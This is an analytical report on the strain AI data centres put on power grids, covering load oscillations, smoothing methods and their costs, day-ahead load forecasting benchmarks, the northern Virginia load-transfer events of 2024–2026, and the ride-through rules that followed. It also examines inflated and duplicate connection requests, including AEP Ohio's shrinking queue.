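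The real incidents are less clear-cut than the theory. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the eastern grid that stopped only when the plant went offline. Choukse and colleagues put the source at about 200 MW and say the event caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues describe what seems to be the same event as an oscillating load that damaged generators hundreds of miles away. The first account is more plausible because it identifies the machine responsible. The event shows that a swing of this size can travel a long way, though this one came from a generator rather than a load.

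Two later cases involved large customers. In Texas, engineers traced a 37 MW oscillation at 23 Hz to one large facility, and it shrank considerably once the facility cut its load. Shamseldein and colleagues don't say what kind of facility it was. In northern Virginia, voltage oscillated at 14.7 Hz for nearly two hours in an area full of data centres, after four nearby hydroelectric generators had shut down for the night. Mughees and colleagues trace this to one campus's control electronics interacting badly with a weakened grid, not to its computing. Neither case shows training cycles harming a generator. Mughees and colleagues report, however, that a May 2026 alert from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, listed AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to drive such oscillations.

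### Smoothing takes a lot of power and little energy

Consider an illustrative 100 MW cluster whose load dips by 60 MW for two seconds. The energy missing from the dip is

60 MW × 2 s = 120 megajoules ≈ 33 kWh,

about half of what an electric car's battery holds. If the dip comes every 20 seconds, the cluster's average load is 94 MW. A battery could hold the grid's side at exactly 94 MW by charging at 54 MW during the two-second dip and discharging at 6 MW for the other 18 seconds. It would need to store only 30 kWh.

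The difficulty is the 54 MW charging rate, which would fill a 30 kWh battery from empty in two seconds. If a battery needs at least 15 minutes to charge safely, charging at 54 MW requires 13,500 kWh of batteries, 450 times the energy that has to be stored. Capacitors, which store little energy but charge and discharge very quickly, suit the shortest dips better.

Smoothing a complete stop takes much more energy. If the cluster's load falls by 80 MW and the utility wants the change spread evenly over 30 seconds, something must absorb ½ × 80 MW × 30 s, or about 333 kWh. Spreading it over five minutes takes 3,333 kWh, a hundred times as much as the two-second dip. The best remedy for the regular dips may therefore work poorly for stops and restarts.

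**Filler computation.** The cheapest equipment for filling a dip in power use is the chips already installed. When they run out of useful work, software gives them pointless multiplications to do. Choukse and colleagues built a version that checks each chip's activity every millisecond and slows training by less than 5%. It also takes up many of the servers' ordinary processors, and a crash in the filler can bring down the training job. Ardestani and colleagues run their filler all the time, but it backs off when it detects that real work is waiting. It reduces performance by less than 3%, and they report that it removed the training pulses completely. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar method, which the company chose partly because it worked on existing machines.

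In the example, filling every dip uses an extra 6 MW on average, or 6% more energy. At an assumed $60 per MWh, that costs a little over $3 million a year. The lost performance probably costs more. A 3% slowdown on 83,000 GPUs is equivalent to switching off about 2,500 of them, and Ardestani and colleagues write that chips and buildings cost far more than electricity.

NVIDIA's GB200 chips can hold their own power above a set floor and limit how fast it rises or falls. This reacts faster than software and doesn't depend on the customer's code. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of rated power on their production trace and found that it used 10.5% more energy. The floor can't go above 90%, and brief peaks reach at least 110%, so a 100 MW job can still move by 20 MW, which is too much if the utility allows only 10 MW.

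The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA, call its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU. Oracle estimates that it lasts one to two years, depending on use, and doesn't consider the feature a practical long-term solution. Oracle was promoting its own software at the time, but it also runs the chips and has to replace them.

Meta first capped its GPUs at 960 watts instead of 1,200, which made room for more chips and raised the site's total computing by about 10%. Such a cap reduces each chip's power swings, but if the spare power goes to extra chips, the site's demand on the grid may swing as much as before.

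**Batteries and capacitors.** Storage wastes the least energy of the three remedies because it gives back most of what it absorbs. Choukse and colleagues favour putting it in the racks, where it also protects the wiring and UPS equipment upstream. They rate it the most expensive remedy to buy but give no prices. Jensen and colleagues tested a rack design in which capacitors and coils absorb roughly the first 50 milliseconds of a swing, then a battery takes over. It turned a sudden 80% drop in power into a decline lasting more than 30 seconds, with no changes to the training software. But the prototype was rated at 10 kW, and a rack of current AI chips can draw more than 100 kW. Another option is one large battery at the site's grid connection, but if it fails, the grid is exposed to the whole swing.

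Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack storage for the regular dips and the chips themselves for starts and stops. This makes financial sense because burning off 3,333 kWh after a stop costs about $200 at the price above, whereas batteries of that size would sit unused most of the time. On this evidence, companies can already remove most of the second-by-second volatility at a cost of a few per cent. Whether they do depends largely on whether the utility requires it, because the generators at risk usually belong to someone else.

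### How well forecasts work up to a day ahead

Smoothing hardly changes the forecaster's job, because the example cluster averages 94 MW over any five minutes with or without a battery. Operators who schedule power plants hours ahead care more about when jobs start and stop and how hard those jobs run the chips. Meier and colleagues say that training sites can start or stop at a moment's notice, which makes them very hard to predict.

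In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed power readings from February to October 2021 for TX-Gaia, a 448-GPU cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its GPUs drew 31.2 kW on average and 66.1 kW at most, and the load once changed by 28.3 kW within five minutes. These figures exclude cooling and ordinary processors, and they include an assumed 40 watts for each idle GPU.

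The researchers trained their models on data from March to June, tuned them on July and tested them on August and September. They compared four methods. Persistence predicts that the load will stay at its current level. The seasonal method repeats the value from the same time yesterday. LightGBM combines many small decision trees. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) is a neural network that takes the previous 24 hours of data as input.

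The seasonal method did badly because the cluster had almost no daily rhythm, one of the main patterns that forecasters rely on for homes and offices. The table gives the results for the other three methods. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the accuracy of a forecast's whole range of possible outcomes, and lower is better. For a forecast that gives only one number, it equals the average error.

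| Period forecast | Method | Average error (kW) | CRPS (kW) | Outcomes inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next hour | Persistence | 0.74 | 0.50 | 82.9% |
| Next hour | LightGBM | 0.79 | 0.48 | 82.4% |
| Next hour | TCN | 0.75 | 0.44 | 88.3% |
| Next 4 hours | Persistence | 1.29 | 0.81 | 83.2% |
| Next 4 hours | LightGBM | 1.36 | 0.82 | 73.9% |
| Next 4 hours | TCN | 1.31 | 0.74 | 88.5% |
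| Next 24 hours | Persistence | 2.80 | 1.61 | 85.7% |
| Next 24 hours | LightGBM | 2.84 | 1.75 | 63.4% |
| Next 24 hours | TCN | 2.74 | 1.46 | 87.6% |

The average forecast error is about 2% of the cluster's average load over the next hour and about 9% over the next day. By this measure, machine learning improves little on persistence, which assumes that nothing will change. Persistence beats both models over one hour and four hours, and the TCN is only 2% better over a day. The TCN has a clearer advantage in estimating the uncertainty of its forecasts, where its score is 8–13% better than persistence.

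### Whether the ranges can be trusted

An operator needs to know how far off a forecast might be to decide how much spare capacity to keep ready. The models therefore also give a range that should contain the actual load 90% of the time. A forecast is *calibrated* if its ranges contain the actual load as often as stated, so about 90 out of 100 outcomes fall inside the 90% range.

LightGBM's day-ahead ranges contained the actual load only 63.4% of the time, instead of the intended 90%. The load therefore fell outside the range almost four times as often as an operator relying on it would have expected. The likely cause is a rise in cluster use in mid-May, from about 250 busy GPUs to about 350. Most of the training data came from before the rise, when forecast errors were smaller, so the model's ranges were too narrow for the busier cluster.

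Yao and colleagues corrected this by shifting the ends of each range according to errors from the previous 14 days, mainly those from times when the cluster was similarly busy. Suppose the model predicts that 95% of the time load will stay below 35 kW, but its recent limits would have had to be 3 kW higher to achieve that. The corrected limit is then 38 kW. The correction raised coverage from 63.4% to 87.3%. The TCN reached 87.6% uncorrected, presumably because its inputs included how busy the cluster had been over the past day. Correcting it widened its ranges for almost no gain.

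The better models' ranges contained the actual load almost as often as intended, though none quite reached 90%. But a well-calibrated range can still be too wide to be useful, like a daily weather forecast of between −40 and 50 °C, which is almost always right. The TCN's day-ahead range averaged 10.9 kW wide, about 35% of the cluster's average load. If a campus averaging 1 GW were equally unpredictable, its 90% range for the next day would span about 350 MW, the output of a medium-sized power plant.

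Good forecast ranges for each hour can still lead an operator to buy too much reserve. If each hour's error had a 5% chance of exceeding a limit and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one exceeding it in 24 hours would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. If all 24 errors moved together, the chance would be 5%. Real errors are close to the second case. In the benchmark, the TCN's errors in successive hours had a correlation of 0.90. When Yao and colleagues took this correlation into account, the reserve needed for a day fell from 9.43 to 7.59 kW. The combined cost of reserves and shortages fell by 7–11% across the three forecast periods.

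TX-Gaia is a poor stand-in for a commercial AI site. Its highest load was about 1,500 times smaller than 100 MW, its chips date from 2017, and many researchers shared it. A site that runs one very large training job would probably be easier to forecast on most days but much harder on the day the job stops. The models' inputs also included the number of GPUs in use and the number of additional GPUs users had requested, which a utility normally can't see. Data centre operators rarely disclose even their past load, according to Meier and colleagues. A utility working from its own meters would probably forecast less accurately than the benchmark. It might do better than the benchmark if the company shared its job schedule, which could easily improve forecasts more than a better model would.

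### Do utilities' own AI tools help?

The Capgemini Research Institute also presents AI as part of the solution. In its survey, 45% of electricity executives said their companies use AI for grid optimisation, and 60% of those already using AI use it for load forecasting. The second figure has a smaller base than the first. If "already using AI" means the 45%, 27% of all respondents use it to forecast load. The share could be at most 60%, if every company uses AI for something.

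These figures also measure use of AI rather than how well it works. To show that AI helps, Capgemini would need forecast errors from before and after companies adopted it, or a comparison with a simple method on the same days. The benchmark compared its two machine learning models with a simple method, persistence, and one of them did worse than persistence at forecasting the next day.

Capgemini's example comes from Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public power company, during a heatwave. Forecasting software should work well in a heatwave because utilities have many years of records of how air conditioning responds to temperature. Those records don't help predict an AI cluster's demand. AI may well be improving utilities' forecasts of ordinary demand, which is valuable, but that is a different problem from the one 77% of the executives said they can't solve.

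Even a perfect day-ahead forecast wouldn't show how much data-centre capacity will be built. Xie and colleagues write a data centre's load in a future hour as K × s, where K is the capacity that companies have built and s is the fraction of it in use. Short-term forecasting predicts s for sites that already have a meter. Better records of s also help planners, because they show how much of its stated capacity a finished site draws. But K depends on whether a developer finds money, permits, chips and customers, which can't be predicted from data on running sites. A utility with applications for three 500 MW campuses could forecast tomorrow's load to within 1% and still not know whether to build for 0 or 1,500 MW.

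## Data centres that disconnect all at once

Some of the largest sudden changes in data centre load on record are drops, although Capgemini's headline is about demand spikes. On 22 July 2026, four weeks after the Capgemini report came out, data centres in northern Virginia switched about 3,800 MW of load from the grid to backup power within two minutes. Engineers call this a *load transfer*.

Unlike power swings caused by computing, a load transfer starts with a disturbance on the grid, such as a short circuit on a power line. It leaves the grid with too much generation, so building more power plants doesn't help. Capgemini's published questions to executives about demand covered variability, forecasting and growth, but not disconnection.

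### From a short circuit to a loss of load

When lightning, a tree or a broken part short-circuits a high-voltage line, a large current flows into the fault and lowers the voltage across the surrounding area. Protective relays detect the fault and open the circuit breakers at both ends of the line, typically within two or three cycles of the alternating current (33 to 50 milliseconds at 60 Hz). The voltage then recovers.

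Many faults disappear by themselves, for example when a branch falls clear of the line, so the breakers close again automatically to check whether the fault has gone. If it hasn't, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. Utilities often program several of these attempts, so a permanent fault causes a series of dips.

Servers can't run through a deep dip for more than a few hundredths of a second, so the UPS takes over immediately. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes three ways in which the site's equipment may then behave:

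- A battery UPS, whether it serves a whole hall or a single rack, normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers.
- A rotary UPS carries the load on a flywheel while a diesel engine starts. The site then usually stays on diesel until staff switch it back by hand.
- Some sites also have controls that count dips. Typically, three dips within one minute move the site to backup power, where it stays until staff reconnect it.

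A counter is a reasonable precaution for one site, but neighbouring sites that use the same limit all leave together.

The sudden loss of load raises the frequency and the local voltage. Lines lose some voltage when they carry a lot of power, so utilities use capacitor banks to raise it again. When the load disconnects, the lines lose less voltage but the capacitors are still connected, so the voltage rises too high until operators or automatic controls disconnect the capacitors.

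### Northern Virginia in July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia. The fault was permanent, so the voltage dipped again whenever the line automatically reconnected, for a total of six dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal, so the voltage was low for about a third of a second in total.

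The grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of load, all from data centres. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of them. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the counters.

The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, puts the number of data centres at 60 and writes that operators had to take drastic action to avoid widespread blackouts. NERC concludes that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, and its account is more convincing because it includes the measurements. Dominion, the local utility, considers disconnecting capacitor banks a normal response, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's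 *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

The loss still surprised grid planners, who had long prepared for a large power plant to fail suddenly, but not for so much load to disappear.

Capgemini's report dates this event to summer 2025, but it happened in summer 2024. The error may come from press coverage, since a 2025 Data Center Dynamics article said the event happened "last summer".

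### Two more faults in 2025

On 17 February 2025, a tree hit another 230,000-volt line, and data centres again moved to backup power. Dominion puts the lost load at 1,800 MW, while *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, on the news site PJM Inside Lines, gives about 1,500 MW. PJM publishes the site and operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia.

The same line had another fault on 19 June 2025. About 1,300 MW at 20 sites switched to backup power, but all of it returned to the grid within 20 to 90 seconds. Dominion credits the data centres, which had changed their settings after talks with the utility. This is encouraging, but the new settings may not explain the quick return. The Virginia State Corporation Commission doesn't report how many voltage dips there were, and if the line's first reclosing attempt succeeded, the dips wouldn't have reached the counters'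 old limit of three.

### The event of 22 July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230,000-volt line near Dominion's Roundtable substation. The likely cause was overheating from incorrectly tightened bolts on a connection. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account of what followed, and Dominion released its own preliminary findings with it. Both companies say the line's protection worked as designed.

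Dominion's log lists each time the breakers closed onto the fault. The intervals are almost the same as in NERC's measurements from 2024:

| Dip | Cause | 10 July 2024: seconds after first dip | 22 July 2026: seconds after first dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original fault | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Immediate reclosing | 0.5 | Less than 1 |
| 3 | One end recloses | 15.9 | 16 |
| 4 | Other end recloses | 21.3 | 21 |
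| 5 | First end recloses again | 76.2 | 76 |
| 6 | Other end recloses again | 81.7 | 81 |

NERC had advised utilities to consider the effect on data centres when they set reclosing schedules, but Dominion was apparently still using the same schedule two years later. With longer gaps between reclosing attempts, the third dip could come more than a minute after the first, and a counter set to three dips in one minute wouldn't be triggered. However, a line with a temporary fault might then stay out of service longer.

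According to the log, the first loss was 2,970 MW and came 24 seconds after the first dip. That timing is consistent with counters that act on the third or fourth dip, but neither company has confirmed that counters were responsible. PJM says only that the sites' response to low voltage was the likely cause.

A second group of data centres, with 1,099 MW of load, disconnected about a minute later. According to PJM, the first loss raised the voltage and their equipment reacted to the rise. The second loss also came ten seconds after the sixth dip in the log, so the equipment at some of these sites may have been counting dips as well.

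Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, about twice the rise in 2024. Automatic controls and operators disconnected capacitor banks, and operators also connected two reactors, which lower the voltage. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour, so generators that had just cut their output had to raise it again.

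In August, PJM Inside Lines wrote that the grid had suffered no significant reliability impacts. In November, when PJM was asking for new rules, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) described serious threats to the grid's reliability and safety. The measurements support the August description of that morning, but the loss was two and a half times as large as in 2024, and data centres in the area are still growing.

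Dominion planned to finish a formal root-cause analysis in September 2026 but doesn't appear to have published it. The company announced the analysis when describing the broken conductor, so it may cover why the line failed but not why the data centres disconnected. Neither company has said how much of the lost load was AI computing, so these events are evidence about data centres in general. AI sites also rely on UPS equipment, though, and are often larger.

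### Why the published totals differ

PJM and Dominion have published readings that give three different totals for the same event:

| What was measured | Before (MW) | After (MW) | Loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load in PJM's whole region | 99,984 | 96,205 | 3,779 |
| Load in Dominion's zone | 17,448 | 13,579 | 3,869 |
| The two waves added together | – | – | 4,069 |

PJM's "approximately 3,800 MW" comes from the first figure, which includes everyone else in the region. Their load was changing too, and a rise of 90 MW in the 65 seconds between the two readings, which is quite possible at eight in the morning, would explain the whole difference from Dominion's figure. By November, PJM was citing "nearly 3.9 GW", which matches the reading for Dominion's zone.

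The two waves add up to 200 MW more than the drop in Dominion's zone, perhaps because some sites from the first wave had already reconnected when the second wave disconnected. PJM's regional load reached its low reading at 7:56:45, before Dominion logged the second wave at 7:57:40, so at least one set of times must be wrong or delayed.

Dominion's zone lost 22% of its load, according to the reading for that zone. This reading is probably the best estimate, because less unrelated load affects it.

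### Can operators predict a load transfer?

Nobody can forecast the minute when a conductor will break, but the size of the resulting loss of demand depends on which sites experience the voltage dip, how much power they are drawing and how their owners have set the equipment. An operator with that information could estimate the loss by simulating a fault on each line. Dominion told the Virginia regulator that it was studying worst-case losses in this way, and it wants more detailed measurements from the points where data centres connect.

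Load transfers are easier to deal with than most kinds of forecast uncertainty. Utilities can ask a running site for its settings and require it to change them, but they can't make a developer decide sooner whether to build.

The same loss is more serious on a small grid. In the frequency formula from the first section, losing 3.8 GW of load with 60 GW of generators running and H at 4 seconds raises the frequency by

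60 × 3.8 / (2 × 4 × 60) = 0.475 Hz per second.

The rate is a seventh as high on a grid seven times that size. Virginia is part of the very large eastern grid, while most of Texas is on a separate, much smaller one. This helps explain why ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, began working on the problem in 2023.

### The Texas rule

The ability to stay connected during a short disturbance is called *ride-through*. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved ERCOT's ride-through rule for large computational loads, which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines, on 9 July 2026. It took effect on 1 August. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets these minimum times:

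| Voltage at the connection, as a share of normal | Minimum time the site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Always |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A site may reduce its load during a deep dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. In general, a site may not use counters that disconnect it because of dips it has to ride through. If its equipment makes a counter unavoidable, the site must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. Both sequences in Virginia had six dips in about 82 seconds, which is just within that requirement.

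After a failure, the owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can order a site off the grid sooner if it considers the risk imminent.

The rule exempts data centres that were running or had permission to start by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed connection agreements by then. ERCOT writes in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that it had approved planning studies for 22,073 MW of large loads by November 2025, and that much of this could be exempt if it met the other conditions. ERCOT may ask exempt sites to reduce their load at times to protect the grid.

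### Why data centres use sensitive settings

A data centre's owner can lose a great deal if the computers stop, but much less if they run on backup power for an hour. Switching to backup power mainly disturbs the grid and its other customers, so each owner has good reason to choose cautious settings even when the combined effect causes trouble for everyone.

The industry also has technical reasons, which its trade group, the Data Center Coalition, set out in *NOGRR Comments* (March 2026). ERCOT's draft would have required sites to tolerate up to 120% of normal voltage for two seconds. The coalition objected that this could wear out power supplies, corrupt stored data and even cause fires, and asked for half a second. It defended counters because repeated dips can also mean that a nearby transformer or cable is failing, in which case the site should disconnect. It also pointed out that existing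 sites follow earlier design criteria.

ERCOT cut the two seconds to one but refused to go further. It argued that when some sites disconnect during a voltage dip, the voltage may overshoot and cause sites that had stayed connected to disconnect too. PJM says this happened in Virginia four months later.

The two sides also disagreed about dips below 35% of normal voltage. The coalition wanted to require sites to stay connected for only 0.02 seconds, because fewer than 10% of faults cause such deep dips. But even correctly working breakers take longer than that to isolate a fault, and every dip in July 2024 lasted at least 0.042 seconds. A 0.02-second requirement would have let sites disconnect during the deepest of those dips. ERCOT insisted on 0.15 seconds, because a single fault that causes such a deep dip could affect several large sites at once.

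ERCOT accepted the coalition's argument about current. Server power supplies draw nearly constant power, so their current rises as voltage falls. At 70% of normal voltage, they need about 143% of their normal current (1/0.7). The draft capped current at 125%, which a fully loaded site would exceed once voltage fell below 80%. ERCOT raised the cap to 150% for up to half a second. It also excused cooling equipment from riding through the deepest voltage dips, because motors behave differently from computers.

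The coalition asked ERCOT to move the exemption date to 30 June 2026. ERCOT refused, noting that it had approved another 3,584 MW of large loads between November and March. Industrial customers also argued that ERCOT has no authority over companies that only buy electricity. They might sue, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said in August that data centres disconnect too early and should stay on during a fault that the line's protection clears normally. He compared them to wind and solar plants, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of similarly sensitive settings. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. The comparison suggests that the problem can be solved, although data centres must also protect their customers'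 computing.

### Federal rules and PJM's proposal

At the federal level, data centres have so far been outside NERC's mandatory reliability standards, which apply to companies such as utilities, power plant owners and grid operators. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, because of sudden load reductions and oscillations that leave operators little or no time to react. The alert lists seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators, which had to answer 33 questions about them by 3 August. However, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that NERC can't penalise companies that don't carry out the actions.

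The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards. Its order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, requires NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by 31 December. FERC also expects rules by then on which data centre companies must register with NERC. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027.

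NERC first proposed registration for sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60,000 volts or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). It later raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100,000 volts. The higher thresholds may leave out many sites that contributed to past events. In July 2024, 60 data centres disconnected and removed 1,500 MW of demand, an average of 25 MW each. Some would still qualify, because NERC's draft definition allows several buildings to count as one site.

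In October, the proposed standards passed their final industry ballot but still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

NERC designed the first phase of its standards to cover connection requirements and the data that planners need to model data centres, including how sites respond to disturbances. This phase doesn't set a minimum for ride-through, but PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027. Until a national rule requires data centres to stay connected, the first phase could help operators predict how much load they will lose in a disturbance.

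PJM wants its own ride-through rules to start on 16 January 2027. Like Texas, it would require sites to recover within two seconds, according to the version presented in September (Egan and Choi, 2026, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*). MISO, which operates the grid in much of the Midwest, has drafted a limit of one second.

PJM's proposal is stricter on older sites than the Texas rule. New data centres would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have a year to comply. PJM forecasts up to 30 GW of new large computational load by 2030, but it already serves about 10 GW, and a rule for new sites alone would not have changed the equipment involved in the July event. PJM also plans to limit how quickly data centres may change their load, including when they return to the grid after a transfer. It aims to develop those limits in early 2027.

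## Connection requests for data centres that may never be built

Much of the load that utilities have to plan for exists only as *connection requests*, which are developers' applications for a stated amount of power at a site, and some of these are speculative. In August 2026, ERCOT was considering requests for more than 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres (Butler, 2026, *Governor Abbott Directs Review of Data Centers Seeking ERCOT Grid Connection*). The data centre share, roughly 427 GW, is nearly four times the 114 GW that the Capgemini Research Institute gives as the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2025.

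### From first contact to a working site

The names of the steps differ between utilities, but a large project usually goes through these five:

1. The developer contacts the utility with a location and a rough size.
2. Engineers add the proposed load to a computer model of the grid and look for problems. In a letter to its customers, AEP Ohio (2025), the state's largest utility, explains that its planners simulated the failure of every line and transformer, first singly and then one after another in pairs. The study produces a list of necessary upgrades and an estimated date.
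3. The developer signs contracts with the utility, typically one for the construction work and one for the electricity service.
4. The utility builds lines and substations while the developer builds the data centre.
5. The site connects and its load grows, often over several years, as the operator installs servers.

A project can fail at any step, so the failure rate depends on when a utility starts counting requests. AES Ohio's *Large Load Adjustment 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of written agreement, from a study request to a service contract, and the company typically needs only one of them to include a data centre in its forecast. A utility that counts only signed service contracts will see far fewer failures than one that counts every phone enquiry. Two executives in Capgemini's survey could therefore have given very different failure rates for the same projects.

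### Why developers apply early and in several places

Xie and colleagues write that a large data centre can be built in 12 to 24 months, while new power plants and transmission lines take three to seven years. A developer who waits for a customer and a loan before applying for a grid connection may end up with a finished building and no power.

First-come, first-served queues add to the pressure to apply early. AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because the lines bringing power into the area were full. It queued later applicants in the order they had first contacted the company. When it studied their projects in 2025, it gave those near the front an estimated connection date of late 2031 and those further back a date of 2033.

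Developers can have a financial reason to file several connection requests for one project, because a delay can cost far more than the extra applications. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports a BNEF estimate that a pause in Texas could cost developers up to $15 billion, which is about $300,000 per megawatt, or $150 million for a 500 MW project. AEP Ohio now charges $100,000 to study a site of that size, so applying to three more utilities at the same price would add $300,000. If each application independently had a 30% chance of getting power in time, filing four instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 30% to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴).

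Because connections are slow, it is rational for developers to apply to several utilities at once. They cannot know in advance which utility will have room, and a developer who applies to only one may fall years behind competitors who applied to more.

Developers also have reasons to ask for more power than they need. If a larger request costs no more, it lets them expand later without rejoining the queue. Rationing can inflate requests further. ERCOT's new process allows it to give a project only part of the capacity requested, so a developer who expects to get half might ask for 1,000 MW to receive 500. Some developers don't plan to run a data centre and hope to sell a site with a power agreement.

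Filing connection requests in several places makes sense for each developer but slows down the others. ERCOT used to study large projects one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of those further along, causing costly restudies and delays (ERCOT, 2026). Longer waits then give developers more reason to file in several places.

### One project on four lists

A developer planning one 500 MW data centre might apply to four utilities, which would together receive requests for 2,000 MW. If each utility reduced the request by 19%, the average failure rate that Capgemini's respondents estimated, it would forecast 405 MW. The four forecasts would total 1,620 MW, more than three times the load the data centre could add.

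If the project is certain to go ahead and all four sites are equally likely, each utility should count 125 MW, 75% less than the 500 MW requested. The forecasts will still be right only in total, because one utility will get all 500 MW and the other three will get none.

Duplicates can also be used to check the 19% itself. Suppose that developers build every project exactly once, that they file a share d of their projects with k utilities, and that they file the rest with only one. The share of requests that comes to nothing is then

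d(k − 1) / (1 + d(k − 1)).

This equals 19% when d is about 8% and k is 4, or when d is about 23% and k is 2. So if more than one project in 12 goes to four utilities, duplicates alone push the failure rate above 19%, even if no developer runs out of money. The survey didn't cover how many projects developers file with several utilities.

Even a request that isn't a duplicate may not produce the demand a planner expects. The table shows what a utility and its neighbours would see in four cases, each starting from a request for 500 MW.

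| What happens to the project | Load here in the planned year (MW) | Load here eventually (MW) | Load on all grids eventually (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer abandons it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer builds it in another utility's area | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| The developer builds a smaller one | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| The developer finishes it three years late | 0 | 500 | 500 |

In the planned year, the utility can't use its own meters to tell three of these four cases apart, even though they call for different decisions. A late project still needs its power line, and a data centre with duplicate requests still needs a power plant somewhere in the region.

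### AEP Ohio's shrinking queue

AEP Ohio provides the best-documented test of how many requests remain when they start to cost money. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 GW by the summer of 2025. Peak demand from all of the utility's customers has been between 8 and 10.5 GW in recent years.

In July 2025, the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, ordered the company to lift its moratorium and introduce a special tariff, a set of prices and contract terms, for data centres. It applies to new sites of 25 MW or more. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out what developers have to do at each stage, and the queue shrank at both of them:

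| Stage | What developers had to do | Load remaining (MW) | Share of 30,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue in summer 2025 | Contact AEP Ohio | About 30,000 | 100% |
| Formal study, by 8 September 2025 | Own, lease or have an option on the land; give an exact location and size; pay $10,000 to $100,000 | 13,023 | 43% |
| Signed contracts, as of February 2026 | Accept minimum payments for up to 12 years; provide collateral or prove financial strength; agree to repay construction costs if they cancel | 5,642 | 19% |

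Capgemini says AEP Ohio cut its outlook by more than half, but this covers only the first drop. After both stages, 19% of the load remained. Capgemini's respondents coincidentally gave the same figure for the share of requests that fail.

The first drop is good evidence that many requests were not serious. About 17 GW left the queue when the next step was a study costing at most $100,000 per site, which is trivial for a campus that costs billions. AEP Ohio didn't announce its 2031 and 2033 connection dates until November, so those dates can't explain the departures. But developers already knew the contract terms, and some serious ones may have left before paying for a study because they found those terms unacceptable.

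The second drop is harder to interpret. In November, the remaining developers learned that none of their 36 sites could get power before about the end of 2031. They then received contracts with heavy obligations. Even a company serious about building would refuse such a contract if it needed power in 2028.

The regional figures are a weak test of whether the long wait drove developers away. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that 4,842 MW of the signed load is in central Ohio and 800 MW is elsewhere. Developers signed for 49% of the studied load in central Ohio, where almost half of that load faced the later date of 2033, but for only 25% elsewhere, where every site had the earlier date. If the wait were the main reason developers left, one would expect the share signed to be lower in central Ohio. However, there were only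 four sites outside central Ohio, so a single developer's decision could have reversed the result.

AEP Ohio hasn't published what became of the projects that left. Some developers may have given up, while others may have gone to another state, decided to generate their own power or signed for less than they first requested. They can also apply again. After the fall from 30 GW, the remaining 5.6 GW is the load developers would commit to on these terms and dates. Real demand is higher if the terms or the wait put off serious customers.

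The starting figure is uncertain too. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation by AEP Ohio's parent company to PJM, puts the Ohio queue at 38 GW. If that figure is right, only 15% of the load reached a signed contract.

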